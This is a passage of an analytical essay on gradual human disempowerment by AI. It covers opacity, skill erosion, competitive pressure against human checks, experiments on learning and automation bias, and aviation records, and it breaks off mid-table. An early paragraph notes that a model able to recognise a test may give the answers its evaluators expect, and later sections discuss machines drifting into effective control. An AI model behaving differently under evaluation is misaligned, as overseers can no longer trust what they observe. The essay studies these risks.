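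Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, updated this worry in the journal *Science* in June 2026. They warned that, unless researchers work to keep AI intelligible, people could end up relying on machines they can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide", in a sentence quoted by Pettersen (2026), in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*. They distinguish three kinds of opacity, and TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* describes the concerns behind them:

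- **Operational opacity** arises when AI systems design and refine other AI systems. People can see that performance has improved, but not how. Horvitz and West want systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations people can examine.
- **Interactional opacity** arises when AI agents communicate with one another in ways that drift from human language and reasoning. The agents may coordinate well while people lose track of why they reach a decision. Horvitz and West want developers to encourage forms of communication that people can follow.
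- **Behavioural opacity** arises when what people observe a system doing is a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere. A model that can recognise a test may give the answers its evaluators expect. Tests should therefore resemble real use more closely.

Engineers could read every message between two agents and still not know how another AI had designed them, or whether they would behave differently outside a test. But Horvitz and West do not think people need to understand every parameter, because even partial understanding can reveal some risks before they become hard to undo. They also fear that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", in which case even clear explanations would be of little use because few people would read them.

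### How fast a skill can disappear

People who can do a task unaided provide one of the best independent checks on a machine, so it matters how long such people remain. Suppose a profession stays the same size, 5% of its members leave each year, and from now on no newcomer learns to work without the machine. After t years, the share of the profession that can still work unaided is 0.95ᵗ. It falls to one half when

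t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 years.

This calculation is only an illustration, and small changes to its assumptions matter a great deal:

| Assumption | Years until half the capacity is gone | Share that remains in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| No newcomer learns to work unaided | 13.5 | None |
| As above, and each year 5% of the skilled people who stay lose the skill | 6.8 | None |
| 20% of newcomers learn to work unaided | 19.1 | 20% |
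| 50% of newcomers learn to work unaided | Never | 50% |

A profession can therefore preserve its skills by training only some of its members to work unaided, but it has to start early. If it waits until half the capacity is gone, and training takes ten years, capacity will fall to 30% of its original level before the first new specialists qualify. The loss is also easy to overlook because the machine keeps doing the work. Controlled experiments can measure how quickly people who stay in a profession lose their skills.

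A profession can start to shrink before machines are good enough to replace it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". If students and employers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to spend years learning or teaching it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. He later admitted he was wrong about the timing. If medical schools had stopped training radiologists then, and 5% of the remaining radiologists had left each year, 40% would have been gone by 2026.

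### When switching off costs too much

Weizenbaum also considered why people keep systems they do not understand. Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, an appreciation of his work, recounts his view that modern society did not need the computer to survive. Governments and businesses became dependent on it only after they had embraced it and reorganised themselves around it. Without computers, they might have found other ways to organise their work, but once they had abandoned the alternatives, removing the computer would have meant rebuilding their organisations.

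The best-known account of where this dependence could lead is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes it at length. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and was disturbed by it before he learned who wrote it. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw "some merit" in the reasoning.

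Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. Society would also grow more complex, until people could no longer make the decisions that kept it running. The machines would then be in effective control, although people had not deliberately handed over power and the machines had not seized it. By then, "turning them off would amount to suicide". If humans did keep control of the machines, he expected a tiny elite to hold all the power, because it would no longer need anyone else's work.

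When Joy raised such fears with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This is probably true but not very reassuring, since people would drift into dependence by getting used to each change.

Kaczynski infers too quickly that people who depend on machines will end up obeying them. A country that cannot live without electricity can still replace a power company that serves it badly. Similarly, a government that cannot do without AI could keep its authority to make decisions if it could replace one AI system with another. His conclusion therefore also requires that people cannot tell when a system serves them badly, or that every available replacement has the same fault.

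### Why societies have served the people in them

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from single machines to whole societies. They observe that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems have never been able to work without people. People don't notice how much this protects them because they have never seen a society without it.

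**The economy.** People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it and customers earn money at their own jobs. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending made up about 70% of US economic output when they wrote, and that workers had been paid around 60% of output for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved to other work. If AI could do almost all cognitive work better than people, there might be no other work to move to. Money would then flow to whoever owned the machines, and businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

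Rising wages during such a transition would not prove that workers were safe. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages first rise and then collapse before machines can do everything. While a few tasks still require people, those tasks hold back the rest of production, so employers pay more for them.

Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. This need gave rulers a reason to educate people and, in many countries, to extend political rights. It also limited rulers, because officials and soldiers can refuse orders. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, for example, members of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. A government with automated police and weapons would not face this risk, and it could use AI surveillance to stop a protest before it grew.

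Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue, as evidence that governments become less responsive when they depend less on their citizens. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies might also become less responsive. But Norway remained a democracy after it discovered oil in 1969, probably in part because it already had strong democratic institutions.

**Culture.** Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. Some harmful ideas spread anyway, but ideas that badly damaged the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful. If machines could create ideas, pass them on and act on them, an idea could spread even if it ruined the people who believed it.

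"Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, is an early example of machines passing on a pattern. Users posted their conversations with it, and later models learned from text that included those posts. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small. The cultural part of the theory is the most speculative, because people still choose most of what they read and watch, even if an algorithm suggests it.

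Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say over what the economy or government does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because machines can make more profitable use of land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

### How competition and mutual reinforcement drive the process

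A company that has people check its machines' decisions will often be slower and have higher costs than one that does not. Suppose checking costs a bank 2% of its revenue each year, and that without it the machines would cause a serious failure once every 20 years, each costing 30% of a year's revenue. Failures would then cost an average of 1.5% of revenue a year, so the bank saves money by not checking.

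Now suppose each failure costs the bank's customers and other banks, combined, as much as it costs the bank. Checking then prevents losses of 3% a year, so it is worthwhile for society, but the bank still saves money by dropping it. A rival that never checks will also look better managed in most years.

Countries face similar pressure. A state that keeps people in charge of its defence or economic planning may fear falling behind one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and colleagues, whose study of competition between states concluded that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

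Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a healthy part of society would correct the others, for instance that a democratic state would regulate companies or that a culture that valued human work would resist replacing it. The first is that the influence of one part on another can also be harmful. Tobacco companies used their wealth for decades to shape laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from AI could use theirs to obtain laws that make them richer.

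Second, fixing one system can put more strain on another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then have money to spend, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes and could decide to stop paying them.

People as a whole could lose influence even if no machine wanted power and each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that arises from many interacting agents. It concludes that much of the response would have to come after companies build the systems, by managing how society adopts them and meeting people's economic needs. On this view, a cap on machine intelligence would not be enough, because machines well below the cap might still replace most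 workers.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing income from AI, and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a limit the more money it costs them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Whether past dependence is reassuring

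People have depended on electricity for generations and still govern themselves, so dependence alone does not end human control. But power stations do not recommend policies, and many engineers understand how they work. Electricity is therefore evidence only about the last step of the chain, from dependence to loss of control.

Markets are a better comparison, since they coordinate millions of decisions in ways no one fully understands. Governments tax and regulate markets and sometimes close them during a crisis, but markets also limit what governments can do. In 2022 the British prime minister Liz Truss announced large tax cuts without saying how she would pay for them. Investors sold government bonds, and she abandoned most of the cuts and resigned within weeks. Markets have therefore reduced the authority of elected governments without ending human rule.

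Kulveit and colleagues can also reply that markets have always consisted largely of people working for and selling to other people. A market in which machines did most of the work and made most of the decisions would lack the protection this gives people. No such market has existed, so we cannot tell from history whether this difference matters as much as they believe.

### Whether people would notice and resist

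*Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid's (2001) reply to Joy, argues that people who predict the effects of a technology often look only at the technology. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer expected uranium to power houses and cars. As late as 1974, experts predicted that the United States would have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century. It had only about 100, because of costs, technical problems, protests and regulation.

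Genetically modified food looked equally unstoppable in the late 1990s, until activists, consumers and regulators intervened. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize was found where it was not allowed. Brown and Duguid conclude that society and technology shape each other, so people should look for what could slow a technology in society as well as in the laboratory.

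Later events have undercut some of their evidence. They listed computers that could process ordinary language among the technologies that always seemed about to arrive, but more than a billion people now use such computers. Resistance has kept genetically modified crops rare in Europe, but farmers in the Americas went on to plant them on a vast scale.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that the feedback loops Kulveit and colleagues describe only make matters worse, as if people would watch their own decline without reacting. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide decline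 less likely. But he thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

Jedlička is right that the theory needs to account for resistance, but his examples do not show that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. A better example is the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, which won limits on how studios could use AI because the studios needed writers. If studios could make equally popular programmes without writers, a strike would cost the studios nothing. People are therefore most able to resist while others still need their work, but most of them may not yet see a reason to resist at that point.

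Jedlička also objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main force in history, but their argument depends more on competition. A country can reject an effective weapon, but it may then be vulnerable to a neighbour that adopts it. Agreements between countries can sometimes remove this pressure, so the outcome is not fixed.

### Whether institutions or aligned machines could help

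Institutions can change the incentives that competition creates. If the bank were legally liable for everyone's losses, each failure would cost it 60% of a year's revenue instead of 30%. Dropping the checks would then save the bank 2% a year but cost it an average of 3%, so it would keep them. Regulators can also require professionals to practise without machines, which would stop the chain at its second step.

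Such rules work only if regulators can tell whether a check is real. A bank could employ people who approve every decision without examining it, and a regulator who did not understand the decisions might not notice. Regulators also need staff with the skills that the rules are meant to preserve. These problems are a reason to act early, but they do not mean that institutions must fail. Records from aviation, medicine and finance show how well human oversight has worked.

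Aligned machines could also defend human interests. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser more capable than any lawyer, people might understand politics better. Advisers could warn their users that a proposed law would weaken voters' power, then help millions of them organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim this is impossible, and their proposal for AI delegates relies on something like it.

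They reply that an aligned machine serves someone in particular. A company's AI may faithfully serve the company, including by lobbying against the public. If companies have far more computing power than citizens do, the companies may win. Loyal advisers would therefore help most if people also kept enough wealth and legal power to act on the advice. People would also need a way to check that the advisers were loyal, which is difficult if only another machine can judge them.

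### Whether talk of rogue machines hides human responsibility

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, with Nobel Suhendra, 2026) argues that the idea of a rogue AI is contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to handle any situation but unable to see that it is following a command to an absurd conclusion. A truly general intelligence would question the command. According to the essay, today's language models, unlike people, cannot do this and therefore cannot take responsibility for what they do.

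This argument seems too optimistic about intelligence. A machine might understand that its instructions did not match what people meant and still follow them, just as a tax lawyer can understand the purpose of a law and still exploit a loophole. A machine also does not need to be generally intelligent to cause harm.

The point about responsibility is more useful and fits gradual disempowerment well. Saying that a machine "took over" a hospital's decisions can hide that managers bought it, cut the training budget and told doctors to follow its advice, and that they could have decided differently each time. However, holding those managers responsible does not solve the problem if each of them made a reasonable choice. A manager who kept paying for human checks might have lost patients to a cheaper hospital. A doctor who has never learned to work without the machine also cannot take much responsibility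 for its diagnoses, even if the law requires the doctor to sign them.

### What would count against each side

The theory of gradual disempowerment risks being compatible with any evidence. Kulveit and colleagues say that prosperity could mask a loss of influence, so neither high nor low wages would clearly refute the theory. Critics are also hard to refute, because they can always say that society will correct itself later. Both sides need to make predictions that could prove wrong.

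Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements, including the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of legislation. Both would be worth tracking, but neither shows whether people have lost control. Laws were growing more complex long before AI, and a company could let machines make most of its decisions while keeping the ability to overrule them. Researchers would learn more from what happens when people try to check a machine, refuse its advice or remove it.

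| Disputed claim | Would count against the theory | Would count against its critics |
|---|---|---|
| People lose the skills they delegate | After ten years of using AI, a profession works as well as before when the AI fails | Unaided performance falls, and refresher training does not restore it |
| Competition punishes checking | Companies that keep real human checks hold their market share without a law to protect them | Companies that drop checks win customers, and those under legal orders to check do so only on paper |
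| Dependence becomes irreversible | A government removes a faulty AI system from an essential service and the service continues | Officials know that a system has a serious fault but keep it because nothing can replace it |
| States serve citizens because they need them | Workers' share of income falls sharply, yet governments respond to voters as much as before | Governments that live mainly off AI profits ignore voters more than similar governments that do not |
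| Loyal machines protect people | AI advisers help ordinary users to defeat proposals from much richer organisations | Richer organisations win more often once both sides use AI |

One of these tests can be run without waiting for an accident. A hospital or tax office could switch off an AI system for a week, with warning and staff ready to restore it in an emergency, and record what people could no longer do. If the week went smoothly, that would be evidence that the organisation could still do without the system. A refusal by managers to run the test because it would be too dangerous would be evidence for the theory.

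## Controlled experiments: what relying on AI does to skill and judgment

The easiest claim to test in the theory of gradual disempowerment is that people lose, or never learn, the skills they delegate. Researchers can randomly choose who practises a task with AI, then test everyone without it. Because the choice is random, a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. Other experiments give people wrong suggestions and measure how often they accept them.

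Researchers usually express such differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. A loss of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and a loss of 0.7 would move them to about the 24th.

### Practising with a machine that gives answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports the best-known experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the pupils practised and then sat an exam on similar problems without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others used "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or "GPT Tutor", which had the solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes and was instructed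 to give hints instead of answers.

During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with only books, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the books group, a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the books group. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, so the harm came from the way GPT Base helped pupils rather than from using AI at all.

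Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils did worse mainly because they used GPT Base as a crutch, rather than because they learned its mistakes. The chatbot answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, so the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tested whether its mistakes carried over by matching each exam problem with the practice problem it resembled. The chatbot's errors of logic on a practice problem made little difference to how its users did on the matching exam problem. If the conclusion is right, a more accurate chatbot would not solve the problem. The pupils also mistakenly thought they had learned as much as everyone else.

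Adults who already have related skills can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 experienced programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. They had up to 35 minutes, and half of them could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. On a 27-point quiz taken immediately afterwards without AI, the assisted group scored 4.15 points (0.74 standard deviations) lower than the other group. The assisted group had not finished the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

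The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a programmer needs to check a machine's work. The unassisted programmers had run into more errors and had to fix them. With only 26 people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a range of 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments of about 15 minutes each, with 1,222 participants in all. In the first, people practised fraction problems, some with help from the chatbot GPT-5, which was then removed without warning. On the last three problems, the people who had lost the chatbot scored 0.45 standard deviations lower than those who had never had it. Part of this gap probably came from the study's design, because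 Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with the chatbot could meet that threshold by copying its answers.

A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before practice began, and the gap shrank to 0.20 standard deviations. People who had lost the AI solved 71% of problems, compared with 77% for the others. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. People who had lost the AI also skipped more problems, although in the second experiment this difference could easily have been due to chance.

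The participants are very unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in 15 minutes. They had missed some practice, and they may also have been less willing to try, especially as they earned nothing extra for correct answers. That reluctance could still matter if it lasted, since people who give up quickly learn less. But Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might have worn off within hours.

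### Experiments in which AI helped or made no difference

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with ordinary ChatGPT. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. All the students then took a test without AI. Those who had been free to use it while studying scored 0.28 standard deviations higher immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, though the later result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The immediate gain may also be overstated, because more students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules during the first test. Without those students, the gain falls to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second test.

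The type of task may explain why these students gained while the Turkish pupils lost. The pupils needed practice solving problems, and the chatbot could solve the problems for them. The undergraduates mostly needed information, and those with AI spent less of their fixed time writing and more reading and searching.

The largest and longest experiment also found a benefit. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers included Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who had led the Turkish experiment. Instructors in applied science and mathematics designed AI tools for their own classes, such as tutors that answered questions with further questions, or simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes got the tools immediately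 and which waited a term. On exams without AI, students in the classes with the tools gained 0.32 standard deviations relative to the others, after adjusting for how earlier classes had done.

This is good evidence that AI can improve what people can do without it. However, some of the gain may have come from the technical support the instructors received and the considerable thought they put into their courses. Students waiting for the tools could presumably use ordinary chatbots at home, so the experiment compares carefully designed AI with whatever students were already doing. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59.

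Other teaching experiments had similar results. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutors and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American exam for admission to postgraduate study. Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations. This average may overstate the benefit of everyday chatbots, because many of the experiments tested AI tutors built for teaching. The quality of the studies also varies. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, cites a review in which only 21% of 56 studies met minimum standards for statistical power, meaning they were large enough to detect a realistic effect.

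Several experiments found that AI help changed people's skills little. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 adults about an hour of logic puzzles with cheap hints, expensive hints or none. Afterwards the three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-hint group took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the group without hints. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game better while they had AI advice but showed no reliable advantage once it was gone. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which GPT-4 helped management consultants with data science, but afterwards they knew no more than colleagues who had used ordinary online resources.

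These results count against the idea that AI assistance automatically damages skill, but they also give little support to the hope that people will learn a skill by watching a machine perform it. The consultants could do data science only while they had GPT-4, so an employer who judged them by their assisted work would have overestimated their own ability.

### Which ways of using AI preserved skill

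Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their participants and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
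| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People who asked the AI only about concepts were nearly as fast as those who handed it the whole task, and scored far higher. People who repeatedly used the AI to fix errors did worst, even though they were busy throughout and took the longest, so looking active is a poor sign that someone is learning.

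The other experiments found similar patterns. In the second fractions experiment, people who mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% for people who asked for hints. The undergraduates who had AI write their essays submitted better ones at first, but this advantage had disappeared a week later, when they wrote without AI. In the logic puzzles, people who worked alone for longer before asking for a hint improved more, but the number of hints they requested made no clear difference.

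However, participants chose how to use the AI, and people who choose to think for themselves may be better at learning anyway. In the fractions experiment, people who had the AI but ignored it later solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% in the group that had no AI. Both groups practised in the same way, so the AI can hardly explain the gap. More capable or motivated people probably chose to ignore it.

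Experiments that randomly assign the type of help are more convincing, and the comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor is the clearest. Fan describes another, by Kumar and colleagues, in which 968 people practised writing empathetic messages with AI feedback and improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that when an AI recommended exercises, people did better on their own afterwards if it had contrasted its choice with an alternative than if it had only justified it.

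Giving learners more to do is not always better. In a semester-long experiment by Alsaiari and colleagues, which Fan also describes, students who got direct suggestions had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who got only prompts to reflect. Beginners may not know what to do with such a prompt. They may also gain less than experts from the same tool. Contractor and Reyes cite research by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, whom the profession relies on to become its next experts.

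The evidence suggests people keep learning when they do the part of the task they will later need to do alone, and use the AI to explain or criticise. But the most convenient tools encourage people to let the AI do that part. In the fractions experiment, 61% of people with the AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which need fewer questions from the user, to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did.

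### Accepting wrong suggestions

A person can have the skill to judge a machine's answer and still fail to use that skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists. For each of 50 mammograms, the radiologists saw a rating they believed came from a new AI system, then gave their own rating on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

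*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller test in which nine doctors read brain scans with and without AI. The AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) on some scans that showed none.

| Doctor's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Healthy brain scans cleared, no AI | Healthy brain scans cleared, false alarm from AI |
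|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures come from comparing right suggestions with wrong ones, so they may exaggerate the harm. Correct suggestions probably raised some scores, and the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. The brain scans allow a fairer comparison because the same doctors also read them without AI, but there were only about three doctors at each level of experience. In both experiments, experience gave some protection. A hospital that lets AI do the work doctors gain experience from may therefore also make them more likely to accept its mistakes.

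These findings also weaken the case for using a doctor as an independent check on AI. If the doctor's errors were independent of the AI's, a doctor who was right 80% of the time would catch 80% of the AI's mistakes. The least experienced radiologists, who rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, caught only 20% of the wrong suggestions.

Automation bias can be weaker than this. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one. In another 29, the advice led them to correct a mistake. The 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right, so 7% understates how often wrong advice misled them. The specialists had made their own estimate first, which may have made them harder to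 sway. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but it made their errors larger when they did.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer.

Newer experiments use language models, which can give an answer and argue for it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found both effects in its title. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several other experiments with doctors. In one, GPT-4 did very well on its own, but giving doctors access to it did not significantly improve their diagnoses. In a later one, doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. The doctors therefore added little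 to the scores, although they might add more in cases unlike those tested.

Explanations do not reliably fix the problem, because they help only readers who can judge whether they are good. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with a visual explanation. In another experiment, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some of the explanations contained errors.

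AI may also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who answered difficult questions without AI declined to answer 36% of the time in one experiment and 44% in another. People who could ask an AI almost never declined. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the rate in a further experiment fell from 35% to 1% when the AI's advice appeared automatically. Rewards for accuracy made people with AI more cautious, but they still declined far less often than people without it.

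The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so the results may not apply to an AI that is usually right. Accepting a reliable AI's answers would often be sensible. But *The Capability Transfer* points out that deferring can be the best choice in every case and still deprive people of the practice that would make them experts.

### Brain activity

In June 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT attracted worldwide attention with *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They asked 54 people from universities around Boston to write short essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Electrode caps recorded the electrical activity of their brains, and the researchers estimated how strongly activity in one area influenced activity in others. This connectivity was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in people who used ChatGPT. After the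 first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just submitted, compared with two of the 18 who had used no tools.

Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people who had written without tools all along. Kosmyna and colleagues suggested that relying on ChatGPT builds up a "cognitive debt".

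The experiment did not find that ChatGPT damages the brain, although many news reports said it did. Connectivity in the first three sessions mostly reflects what people were doing at the time, and someone who pastes in a chatbot's paragraphs has less to think about. People also predictably struggle to quote an essay they did not write. Only the fourth session could reveal a lasting effect, and only nine people in it had switched from ChatGPT to writing without tools. Those nine were doing so for the first time in the experiment, while the comparison group had already practised it three times.

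In a published comment, Milan Stankovic and colleagues criticised the paper's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in how it reported results. They also doubted that other researchers could reproduce the analysis from what the paper disclosed. The analysis is especially important because 32 electrodes give 992 directed connections between pairs in each frequency band. Without correction for multiple comparisons, about 50 of these would pass the usual significance test by chance alone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of lasting harm. Tests of what people can do without AI are more informative and more directly measure what matters.

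### From weeks to decades

Few experiments test whether a loss lasts. In one that did, by Barcaui and described by Fan, 120 students studied with or without a chatbot and took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. But the chatbot users had not learned the material as well in the first place, so the result is weak evidence about whether experts forget what they already know.

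Records of ordinary use cover longer periods than experiments but separate causes less cleanly. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined an online mathematics platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, students' scores on problems that a chatbot could easily solve fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones, relative to their scores on other problems. Cheating with AI would explain the rise, and lost learning would explain the fall. It is hard to think of another explanation that fits both, but the students were not randomly assigned to use AI.

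Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment. Their experiments show that help with a task can reduce what people do without it, which supports one part of that theory. But a loss after 15 minutes might grow with years of use, level off, or disappear as people learn when not to use the tool. The positive results have the same limitation, because Li and colleagues observed few classes that used the tools for more than one term.

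Employers could run longer experiments. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes that they introduce an AI tool to different teams in random order and regularly test everyone without it. If the teams that had used the tool longest did worst, the tool would be the likely cause. Employers could also randomly assign some teams extra practice without AI to find out whether this prevents any decline. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. In the much-discussed colonoscopy study, for example, the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed.

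Even a perfect experiment of this kind could not show whether a society will keep enough experts. Experiments measure the average effect on individuals, but a profession could keep enough experts even if average skill fell, or run short even if its current experts lost no skill. Both outcomes depend on what schools, employers and governments do, which an experiment holds fixed.

Comparison groups that don't use AI may also become hard to find. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, about 35% and 25% of the programmers asked to work without AI used it anyway.

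## Field records: aviation, medicine, finance and human oversight

Most experiments on AI and skill last minutes or weeks, but factories, airlines and stock markets have relied on automation for decades. Their records show what happens when experienced people have to take over from a machine or catch its mistakes, though causes are harder to identify from records than from experiments.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why human takeovers from automated systems often go badly. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to operators. The operators must then watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

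Operators usually take over because something unusual has gone wrong, so the work needs more skill than normal, but they have had less practice. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, and nobody has time for that in an emergency. She reported a concern that automated plants depended on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation of operators would never have those skills.

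Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Engineers also often install a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. In such cases, Bainbridge wrote, "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

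Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators almost never get to practise on the job.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months later. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, used them to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

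The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet, and the captain had just left the cockpit to rest. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected when the speed readings became inconsistent, and the two copilots had to fly by hand.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
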